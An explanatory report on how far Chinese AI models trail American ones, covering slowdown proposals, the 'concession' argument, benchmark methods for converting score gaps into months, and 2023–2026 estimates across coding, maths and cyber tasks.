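# The United States–China AI Gap and What a Slowdown by Western Developers Alone Would Concede

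## What is a one-sided slowdown, and why does China come into it?

A one-sided slowdown is a deliberate slowing of artificial intelligence (AI) development by Western developers that Chinese developers do not match. American companies build the most capable AI systems, and most recent estimates put Chinese companies a few months to about nine months behind. People who think AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe want the leading companies to slow down. The usual reply is that Chinese companies would carry on and take the lead, leaving the world in more danger than before.

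### The models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The standard rises quickly. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier model then but is far from one now. Building a frontier model takes a lot of compute, the processing power used to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls, government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, to keep the best of this hardware out of China.

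The main American developers are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. The Chinese developers that come up repeatedly are DeepSeek, the start-up whose cheap R1 model upset world stock markets in January 2025; Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that makes Kimi; Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which makes GLM; and the technology giant Alibaba, which makes Qwen. All four released or previewed a strong new model between April and August 2026, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report.

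The leading American companies keep their best models closed, so customers pay to use them over the internet without getting a copy. Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. One practical reason, according to a technology specialist in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), is that programmers around the world then test and improve the model for free. Openness also affects any plan to slow down, because nobody can recall a model once other people have copies of it.

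### How the race with China became an argument

Talk of an AI race took hold in Washington in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes what followed. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls in October 2022. After ChatGPT appeared a month later, some officials came to believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at almost any intellectual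 task) would gain lasting dominance.

The same argument has also been made against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that a bill requiring safety tests on powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". Politicians in both parties talk about beating China, as the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell did at a Senate hearing in May 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites that hearing and argues that the arms-race framing has led to a sacrifice of regulation at home.

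Critics reply that the race is largely an American invention. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that "US-associated actors" had constructed and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says that the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies. These sources are not fully independent, since the Transformer article grew out of a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Even if people in Washington gain from telling the story of a Chinese race, that doesn't show it is false, and Chinese models did get much better.

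China became the standard objection to slowing down in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, which eventually drew 31,810 signatures, asked for a pause that would "include all key actors", with a government moratorium if the labs would not agree to one. The day after the letter made news, Meyer (2023) collected the objections in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, including one from the technology investor Daniel Petre, who asked: if OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all stopped, "do you really think the Chinese are going to stop?"

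Within days of the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. That was reasonable when China was well behind, but it is much harder to defend when the US lead is a matter of months.

In July 2026, many workers at AI labs asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to keep up.

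### Four things called a slowdown

People use "slowdown" for at least four different arrangements, and a good deal of the quarrel over China comes from mixing them up.

**One company delays its own model.** In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei said that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay like this therefore helps the company's American rivals first. As long as OpenAI and Google carry on, the best American model at any given date is nearly as good as it would have been without the delay, and the gap with China hardly changes.

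**All American developers pace themselves.** Pacing is the 2026 term for choosing how fast frontier capabilities advance, rather than stopping. If every American frontier company did it, the American frontier would move more slowly, putting the lead over China at risk. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why this is hard to achieve. Everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but a company that slows alone risks losing to its competitors, so each has a reason to keep going. Some forms of agreement between competitors are also legally difficult, and Amodei thinks they would need the government's support.

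**A Western government could impose a slowdown by law.** The law would bind reluctant companies as well as willing ones, so those willing to slow down would not fall behind domestic rivals. But a developer in Beijing could ignore it, and it might also push work abroad. *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous. One participant, Nora Belrose, predicted that the least safety-minded researchers would go to work for labs in countries that had not paused, without necessarily moving there, and that those countries' governments would invest heavily while they had the chance. No country has yet tried such a pause, so these forecasts are untested.

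**The United States and China halt together.** Under a treaty that each side could verify, neither would gain on the other, so this is the only one of the four arrangements that is not one-sided. China might refuse to sign, or sign and cheat, but those problems differ from the ones a one-sided slowdown raises. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirizes the confusion between a joint pause and a one-sided one. In it, a supporter keeps proposing a deal with China, and an opponent keeps answering that America must not pause alone. It quotes the campaign group PauseAI, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher David Krueger, all of whom ask for an international pause.

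The distinction between a one-sided and a joint slowdown is a little less clear than the satire suggests. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of a deal is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, development would resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. The plan begins as a one-sided slowdown and may become a joint one.

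### The concession argument

The case against slowing down alone is that it would concede the lead to someone worse. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. The lead is short compared with the slowdown.
2. Chinese developers would keep their pace while Western developers slowed.
3. The Chinese developers who took the lead would be less careful than the Western ones who lost it.
4. It matters for the outcome who leads.

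People often accept or reject these as a package, though the evidence for each is of a different kind.

Researchers can estimate whether the lead is short by testing how capable the models are and comparing their release dates. How long a slowdown would have to be is a judgement about how much safety work remains, and experts disagree widely about that. The Astral Codex Ten account of the 2023 debate gives a toy case: if the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the West should pause for just under two years and use all of that time for safety work. But the account also notes that nobody may know when the danger is close or how long the lead is. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead, and he sees this as a reason to seek a deal with China. Someone who wants a six-week delay can disagree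 with Lifland about how long a slowdown must be and still agree with him about the size of the lead.

There is decent evidence that Beijing is not rushing towards AGI. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's main blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralise the country's compute, as a state-led push for AGI would require. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This is weaker evidence against the premise that China would keep its pace, which requires only that companies like Moonshot and DeepSeek go on releasing better models, and they have commercial reasons to do that. China's top leaders have also called for faster AI development, as ABC News reported. But if Chinese developers make part of their progress by learning from American models, a slower American frontier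 would slow them too, even if China's intentions stayed the same. China could also speed up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that it may feel compelled to race if the American story about a race takes hold.

Developers' carefulness can be judged by what they publish about safety, how their models behave when outsiders test them, and what their governments require. In 2023 people mostly relied on assumptions instead. Belrose predicted that countries outside a pause would be less safety-conscious. Astral Codex Ten added the more general worry that a badly enforced pause would hold back the wrong companies, because those that care most about safety are the most likely to obey it. Krueger takes nearly the opposite view of China, which he says "has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating" than America has.

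The premise that it matters who leads is the hardest to test, because nobody has yet seen what a decisive lead in AI does. The evidence is mostly argument, with some support from the history of other technologies. The premise also combines two fears. One is that a careless leader will lose control of its AI, which depends on the premise about carefulness. The other is that an authoritarian government will use AI to dominate everyone else, which could happen however careful Chinese engineers are. According to DW, Washington believes that whoever controls the most advanced systems will probably dominate militarily and economically for years. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in one model is supposed to lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

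The Future of Life Institute went further in 2023 and said that nobody wins by developing AI that may be uncontrollable. If that is right, being ahead protects people from losing control of AI only if the leading country is willing to give up some of its lead to go more slowly.

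## How is a gap between AI models turned into months?

The first premise of the concession argument, that the lead is short, rests on a figure in months, but no test of an AI model is scored in months. These tests, called benchmarks, are sets of tasks, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. To convert scores into months, researchers place all the models on a common scale of capability and find the level of the best Chinese model. The lag is the time since the best American model was at that level.

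Gaps in percentage scores are simpler to calculate than gaps in months, but their size depends almost entirely on the test. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, then DeepSeek's newest model, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both models got 96% on problems from one maths competition, which mostly shows that the problems were too easy to separate them. On a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 got 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 32%.

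### One scale for many tests

CAISI's solution comes from Item Response Theory, a statistical method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. The AI models take the place of the students, and the benchmark tasks take the place of the exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

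The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. That chance is 73% for a model one unit above the task's difficulty and 27% for a model one unit below.

Both θ and δ are unknown at first, so a computer starts with guesses and adjusts them all together until the predicted chances fit the recorded successes and failures as closely as possible. A task is rated hard if only models that do well on other tasks can solve it, and a model is rated capable if it solves hard tasks. Although each rating depends on the other, the method works as long as the tests overlap. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their shared results on B put all three tests on one scale. Only differences on that scale are meaningful, because adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Each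 organisation therefore picks its own zero, and it also picks its own unit.

The research organisation Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that sets how fast scores rise as models improve. Epoch estimates all three together, with a range of plausible values for each, according to its *Methodology*. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because it is hard to distinguish models whose scores are all near the top or bottom of a benchmark. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

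Benchmarks also differ in slope, or how fast scores rise as models improve, so a gap in percentage points can't be read as months. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks of equal difficulty but different slope. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. At the recent pace of the best models, that ten-point ECI rise takes eight or nine months, so the same period of progress corresponds to a gain of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

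The method's weak spot is its assumption that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, grant that this is false and defend it as the simplest thing to try. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then compared the predicted scores with the real ones. The predictions were good wherever there was plenty of data, with some exceptions. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involves images, and for Gemini models the reverse was true. However, the capability of the best models rose in a nearly straight line over time even though the fit used no release dates, which makes it reasonable to convert points into months.

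### From a place on the scale to a date

Companies release models every few weeks or months, so the frontier moves in jumps, and a Chinese model rarely matches an earlier American model's score exactly. An analyst can report the dates of the American models that scored just above and just below it, or draw a straight line through the successive record-holders and find when the line passed the Chinese score. Epoch AI instead takes the best Chinese model available on each day and counts back to the last time the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. Averaged over the days since 2023, the lag is seven months.

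The length of the lag depends on what counts as "no better." Epoch AI did a similar calculation for open-weight and closed models between January and May 2026, which is close to a comparison of China with America because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. It treated an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin, and got an average lag of four months. When it required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, it got six months from the same data.

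The estimated lag also depends on the day it is measured. It grows by a day every day between Chinese releases and then drops suddenly with a new release, so an estimate made on launch day gives the shortest lag. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the best Chinese model on 15 July was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. The trend line of record-holding models had passed its score about eight months earlier. The next day Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and the lag fell to about five months by the same measure.

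The number of points a month is worth also changes. The frontier has gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. Epoch AI found that models without that ability had been gaining six points a year. A ten-point gap equals 20 months at the old pace and less than nine at the new one. If American progress speeds up, Chinese developers can appear to catch up when the gap is measured in months, even if they are still just as many points behind.

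### DeepSeek V4 Pro, worked through

CAISI built its scale from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The published comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models covers nine benchmarks. DeepSeek scored 800 points, plus or minus 28, and GPT-5.5 scored 1260.

The points work much like chess ratings. A lead of 400 multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, according to a later joint report by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the first of these being the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead, so its odds were better by a factor of

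10^(460/400) ≈ 14

If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds on the same task are about 14 to 1, which means it succeeds about 93% of the time. On an easier task that DeepSeek solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 99% of the time. On a harder one that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61% of the time. The same 460-point gap can therefore mean a difference in success rates of about 43, 9 or 51 percentage points, depending on how hard the task is.

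The 460 points measure how far ahead the American frontier was in the spring of 2026, but they don't give the lag in months. For that, CAISI needed the American model at V4 Pro's level, which was GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and DeepSeek released V4 Pro in late April 2026, so the lag was about eight months.

If GPT-5 also stands at roughly 800, the American frontier climbed some 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or a little over 50 a month. The 28-point margin of error on DeepSeek's score then comes to only about half a month. The choice of tests is a much bigger worry than this statistical noise. CAISI calculated that on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. DeepSeek's technical report was more modest, placing the model roughly three to six months behind the best in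 a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

V4 Pro did worst on tests missing from DeepSeek's report. They included the hacking exercises, a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, and PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published it, so DeepSeek cannot inspect the questions or repeat the test. As a US government body, CAISI also has some stake in finding that America leads. CAISI says it fixed its set of benchmarks in advance and did not select any based on results.

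That answers the charge of cherry-picking well, but it doesn't settle whether the suite was fair to begin with. The published comparison has only one test of hacking and one of abstract reasoning, and DeepSeek did badly on both. The five areas count equally, so those two tests carry two-fifths of the weight. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only some of the tasks.

The better reason to believe the eight-month estimate is that Epoch AI got nearly the same match using a different formula and set of benchmarks. It scores V4 Pro at 149.24, just below GPT-5's 150. The two-month estimate looks too short for this model.

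### Kimi K3, looking back and looking forward

Kimi K3 was stronger evidence that China had caught up. In July 2026 it ranked third in the world on the index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within days, the blogger scaling01 (2026) worked out what that meant in months in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, which separates two measures that people often confuse. The lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level.

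| What scaling01 measured for Kimi K3 | Months |
|---|---|
| Lag on the Artificial Analysis index, from the nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Lag on the same index, from trend lines | 2.9 |
| Lag on an estimated ECI, from the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Lag on the same ECI, from trend lines | 6.1 |
| Forward-looking gap to Claude Mythos Preview, from the Chinese trend line | 11 (8.7 to 14.4) |

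The central estimate on the Artificial Analysis index was about 1.5 months, less than a third of the ECI figure. scaling01 attributes the difference to how the index is built. Artificial Analysis sets the weights by hand and gives 58% of the total to short coding problems and agentic tasks, in which the model carries out a job in several steps. A high score on such work is good evidence that K3 is useful day to day, but weaker evidence that it matches the American models in general ability.

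The ECI figure was provisional. Epoch had not yet published a score for K3, so scaling01 calculated one, 155.53, from Epoch's first few test results and some that Moonshot had reported. By September, Epoch AI scored K3 higher, at 157.33, even though more outside testing might be expected to lower a score based partly on the developer's own results. K3 was still between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months did not change. On Epoch's trend line, the revision alone shortens the lag from almost seven months to about five. Epoch also gives a 90% range for K3's score, from 154.74 to 159.70. The trend line passed those two values about seven and about three months before K3 came out, so the data is not precise enough to give the lag to the nearest week.

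To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 asked when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. Anthropic had published a score for Mythos only on its own version of the index, and that score converts to an ECI of about 161. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos launched. Extending the trend line of Moonshot or Z.ai alone gives a little under nine months. These gaps are all measured from April, so the remaining wait at K3's launch in July was less than eight months.

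If both countries were progressing along parallel straight lines, the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps would be the same. They differ here partly because Mythos Preview was above the American trend, while K3 was far from it. The forward-looking gap is more relevant to a slowdown, since it gives the time until Chinese developers reach the level at which Western ones slowed down. It is also much less certain, because it extends a line well past the last data point and assumes that Chinese progress would continue at the same rate whatever the Americans did.

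### What pushes the figure up or down

**Choice of benchmarks.** The lag differs from skill to skill, so whoever picks the tests can strongly influence the answer. According to scaling01's count, 24 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for K3 covered vision or work as an agent, and none covered hacking, biology or chemistry. K3 beat every other model at building attractive web pages, but on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. It did even worse at hacking. UK AISI / CAISI gave it 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models managed to run code of their own choosing on about 20 of them, while K3 did so on none. K3's overall hacking score is based on this benchmark alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

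Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects on these grounds to treating the gap as a single distance. One alternative is to report a separate lag for each skill. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that in hacking alone, the British institute matched recent open-weight models with closed ones from four to seven months earlier. That figure would be more useful than any general index to someone worried about cyberattacks.

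**Contamination.** If a model was trained on the test questions, its score partly measures memory. A developer can also train hard on the kinds of task found in well-known benchmarks without seeing the questions. Private tests are the main protection against both. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of eight private and nine public benchmarks, found that open-weight models lagged by eight to ten months on the private ones and four to six on the public ones. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because their developers push harder for good results on public benchmarks, and warns that its own estimate may therefore be too short. Publishing CAISI's tests would answer the objection that outsiders can't check its work, but would also let developers train for them.

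A gap measured by release dates can differ from one measured by completion dates, because developers finish models before releasing them. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Chinese companies presumably also use their models internally before release, so the measured gap is off only by the difference between the American and Chinese delays. scaling01 believes that American developers do more safety testing and that this could add about a month to the real gap.

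Epoch AI can score a model only if it has enough public results, and the leading closed companies sometimes withhold their best models for commercial or safety reasons. When they do, the true lead is longer than the measured one, but people outside the companies can only guess by how much.

**Running costs.** A benchmark gives the same credit for a solved task whether the answer cost a few cents or many dollars. scaling01 argues that this favors K3, a very large model that reasons less efficiently than its American rivals, and that the difference would matter if the two countries ever had to run AI on a huge scale with limited chips. The bias may work against DeepSeek. CAISI compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar capability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. These are customer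 prices, which may not match what the companies spend on computing.

Each time Epoch AI adds benchmarks or models, it refits its whole index, which changes existing scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.60 in the data behind Epoch's comparison of the two countries and 146.47 in its September 2026 figures, though the model had not changed. At its current pace, the frontier takes about a month and a half to rise by that much. American scores change too, so the lag need not shift by the same amount. But two estimates that differ by a month may simply come from different versions of the index.

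## How far behind are Chinese models, and is the gap shrinking?

Most estimates from late 2025 to late 2026 put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones. The lag is shorter than it was in early 2024, but since then it has gone up and down without a clear trend. It also varies a lot by skill. In the summer of 2026 a Chinese model led the world at building web pages but was far behind at hacking.

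### From 2023 to the spring of 2026

Between 2023 and December 2025, when the data end, American companies built every model that reached the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The 14-month lag probably dates from the spring of 2024, when Chinese developers still had not matched GPT-4, released 14 months earlier.

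The gap can change quickly. In July 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 on the index, less than two points below Grok 4, which the American company xAI released the same month. By December the best Chinese score had risen by less than a point, to DeepSeek-V3.2's 146.5, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 154.2, so the gap had grown to nearly eight points.

Epoch AI later found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Most of the difference between this figure and the earlier seven months comes from differences in definitions, so the two figures aren't good evidence that the lag nearly halved.

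The rule for calling two models level matters most. It was a one-point margin when comparing the two countries, but a test of statistical significance when comparing open and closed models. The significance test favors the model that is behind, because the scores are quite uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, so a model can be several points behind and still count as level. Epoch's stricter rule gave a lag of six months.

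The seven-month average also includes 2023 and 2024, when China was further behind. The two comparisons cover slightly different models, since the open-weight group leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and includes a few open American models. This difference probably matters less, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open.

The gap in points is another reason to doubt that the lag halved. Open models were on average eight points behind in those five months, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that improvement.

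Other estimates from that spring were closer to seven months than to four. In April, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The same month, the China researcher Kyle Chan told a committee of the House of Representatives that Chinese models lagged by "several months or more", and that American models had a clear lead in maths, coding and long tasks that a model carries out by itself.

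### Gaps in per cent

Other estimates of the gap were much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026, according to *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), published in Fortune. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 39 points ahead of Dola-Seed 2.0, made by TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

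A lead of 39 points means that Opus 4.6 should win about 56% of the votes between the two. The 2.7% figure means very little, because it is 39 divided by a rating of roughly 1,450, and the zero on this scale is also arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6%. Still, Chinese models did catch up on this measure. In May 2023, GPT-4 was more than 300 points ahead of the best Chinese model, enough to win about 85% of the votes. But Arena measures which answers people like, and people can like two models equally even when one is better at difficult work.

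Bloomberg Intelligence publishes a different percentage, which measures how far Chinese models' benchmark scores fall short of US models' scores. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the shortfall was 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had just reached the top of a world ranking for agentic coding. Like Stanford's 2.7%, these percentages can't be converted into months at a fixed rate.

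### How Kimi K3 changed opinion

Until July 2026, American AI leaders and policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Axios declared the commanding American lead "gone". K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of building web pages, and it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general text ranking. By August, DW was describing China as "just a few months" behind, down from as much as five years.

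The best evidence for K3 is its result on AA-Briefcase, which got less attention. The test consists of long office jobs, in which a model works through large collections of files and produces spreadsheets, presentations and mock-ups. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gave K3 a rating of 1543, just below Fable 5 (1574) and above GPT-5.6 Sol (1501). Moonshot's previous model, K2.6, had scored 816. The tasks are private, so K3 can't have memorised them. But it was slow, taking nearly an hour per task, and it cost more to run than Opus 4.8, although Axios had called it 40% cheaper.

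Clark agreed that the gap was closing but thought K3 was brittle in a way that suggested "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to do well on popular benchmarks at the expense of other abilities. He quotes Moonshot's own statement that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that Liang, DeepSeek's founder, said the same month that China was six to 18 months behind, mainly for lack of computing power. That is one competitor's judgement rather than a measurement, but he has no obvious reason to understate Chinese AI's abilities, except perhaps to get more chips.

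Opinion shifted more than the broad measurements did. On Epoch's trend line, K3 shortened the lag from about eight months to about five, which was a big change for a single release but still left US models ahead.

### Hacking, maths and long tasks

**Hacking.** In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. Both of the new models it tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are Chinese. The institute's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

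The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older.

The higher figure comes from The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and wasn't the best American model of its time. AISI regards this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the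 next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

Both matches are with American models from before April 2026. That month, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its figures didn't predict when open-weight models would make similar jumps.

In a July test by UK AISI / CAISI, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one run out of ten, compared with six and seven out of ten for the best American models. It was still a clear improvement on GLM-5.2, which was only about a month older and averaged step 11. On exercises involving flaws in Chrome, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

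The institutes ran only some of their usual tests on K3 and did not report a lag in months. The simulation also has no one trying to stop the attacker. But a difference of more than eleven steps out of 32 is too large to dismiss as noise. Chinese models caught up with the American hacking ability of early 2026 faster than they had caught up the year before, but the best American models moved far ahead in the spring.

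In maths, the gap depends on how hard the problems are. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 93% on one set of competition problems, slightly more than GPT-5, and 84% on another, where GPT-5 scored 92%. The gap is clearer on FrontierMath, which is much harder. Epoch's results from around the start of 2026 put Chinese open-weight models about seven months behind on FrontierMath, and further behind on the harder problems, according to Aigazine's *chinese ai models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks*. In July, Kimi K3 still trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath.

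**Software and other long work.** K2 Thinking fixed 56% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects. Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older, fixed 67%. K2 Thinking and the American models scored almost the same on a broad test of academic knowledge. There are fewer measurements for software projects that take days. Chan counted long tasks among the American strengths in April, and AA-Briefcase is evidence that K3 closed much of that gap for office work three months later. But K3 did badly on the network attack, which is also a long task.

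### The autumn of 2026: 3% or nine months?

In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap had shrunk to about 3%. Seven weeks later, the headline of a Tom's Hardware article on Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a figure of "up to nine months".

The 3% figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea, who published it on 5 October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. A Chinese account of Lea's report, 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), gives the scores on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks. V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4. The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score, so the 3% appears to compare one Chinese model with one American model on a single benchmark.

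The gap between those two scores can look larger when measured by marks lost. V4.1 Flash lost 18.9 marks out of 100 and Anthropic's model lost 16.6, so the Chinese model lost 14% more. V4.1 Flash also ranked sixth, though Lea warned that rankings like this change.

The nine-month figure probably comes from DeepSeek's own researchers. In October they privately estimated that they were three to six months behind, and that the gap could grow to nine if they lost all access to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported the estimate the day before the headline appeared.

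The two figures point in opposite directions because the 3% compares models that existed in September, while the nine months is a forecast about later models. That forecast applies only if American companies stop distillation entirely. Chinese developers could have been very close on LiveBench in September and still be about to fall behind.

Some signs of that appeared in November. According to unnamed sources in a Reuters report, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation were working. New American limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which uses an existing, much smaller model. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year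 or more if it loses access to overseas computing power.

Longer intervals between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at launch as before. If a developer releases a model every six months, its lag is on average three months longer than on launch day, and if it releases one every year, six months longer. Releases from other Chinese developers would offset some of this increase, unless they have the same problems.

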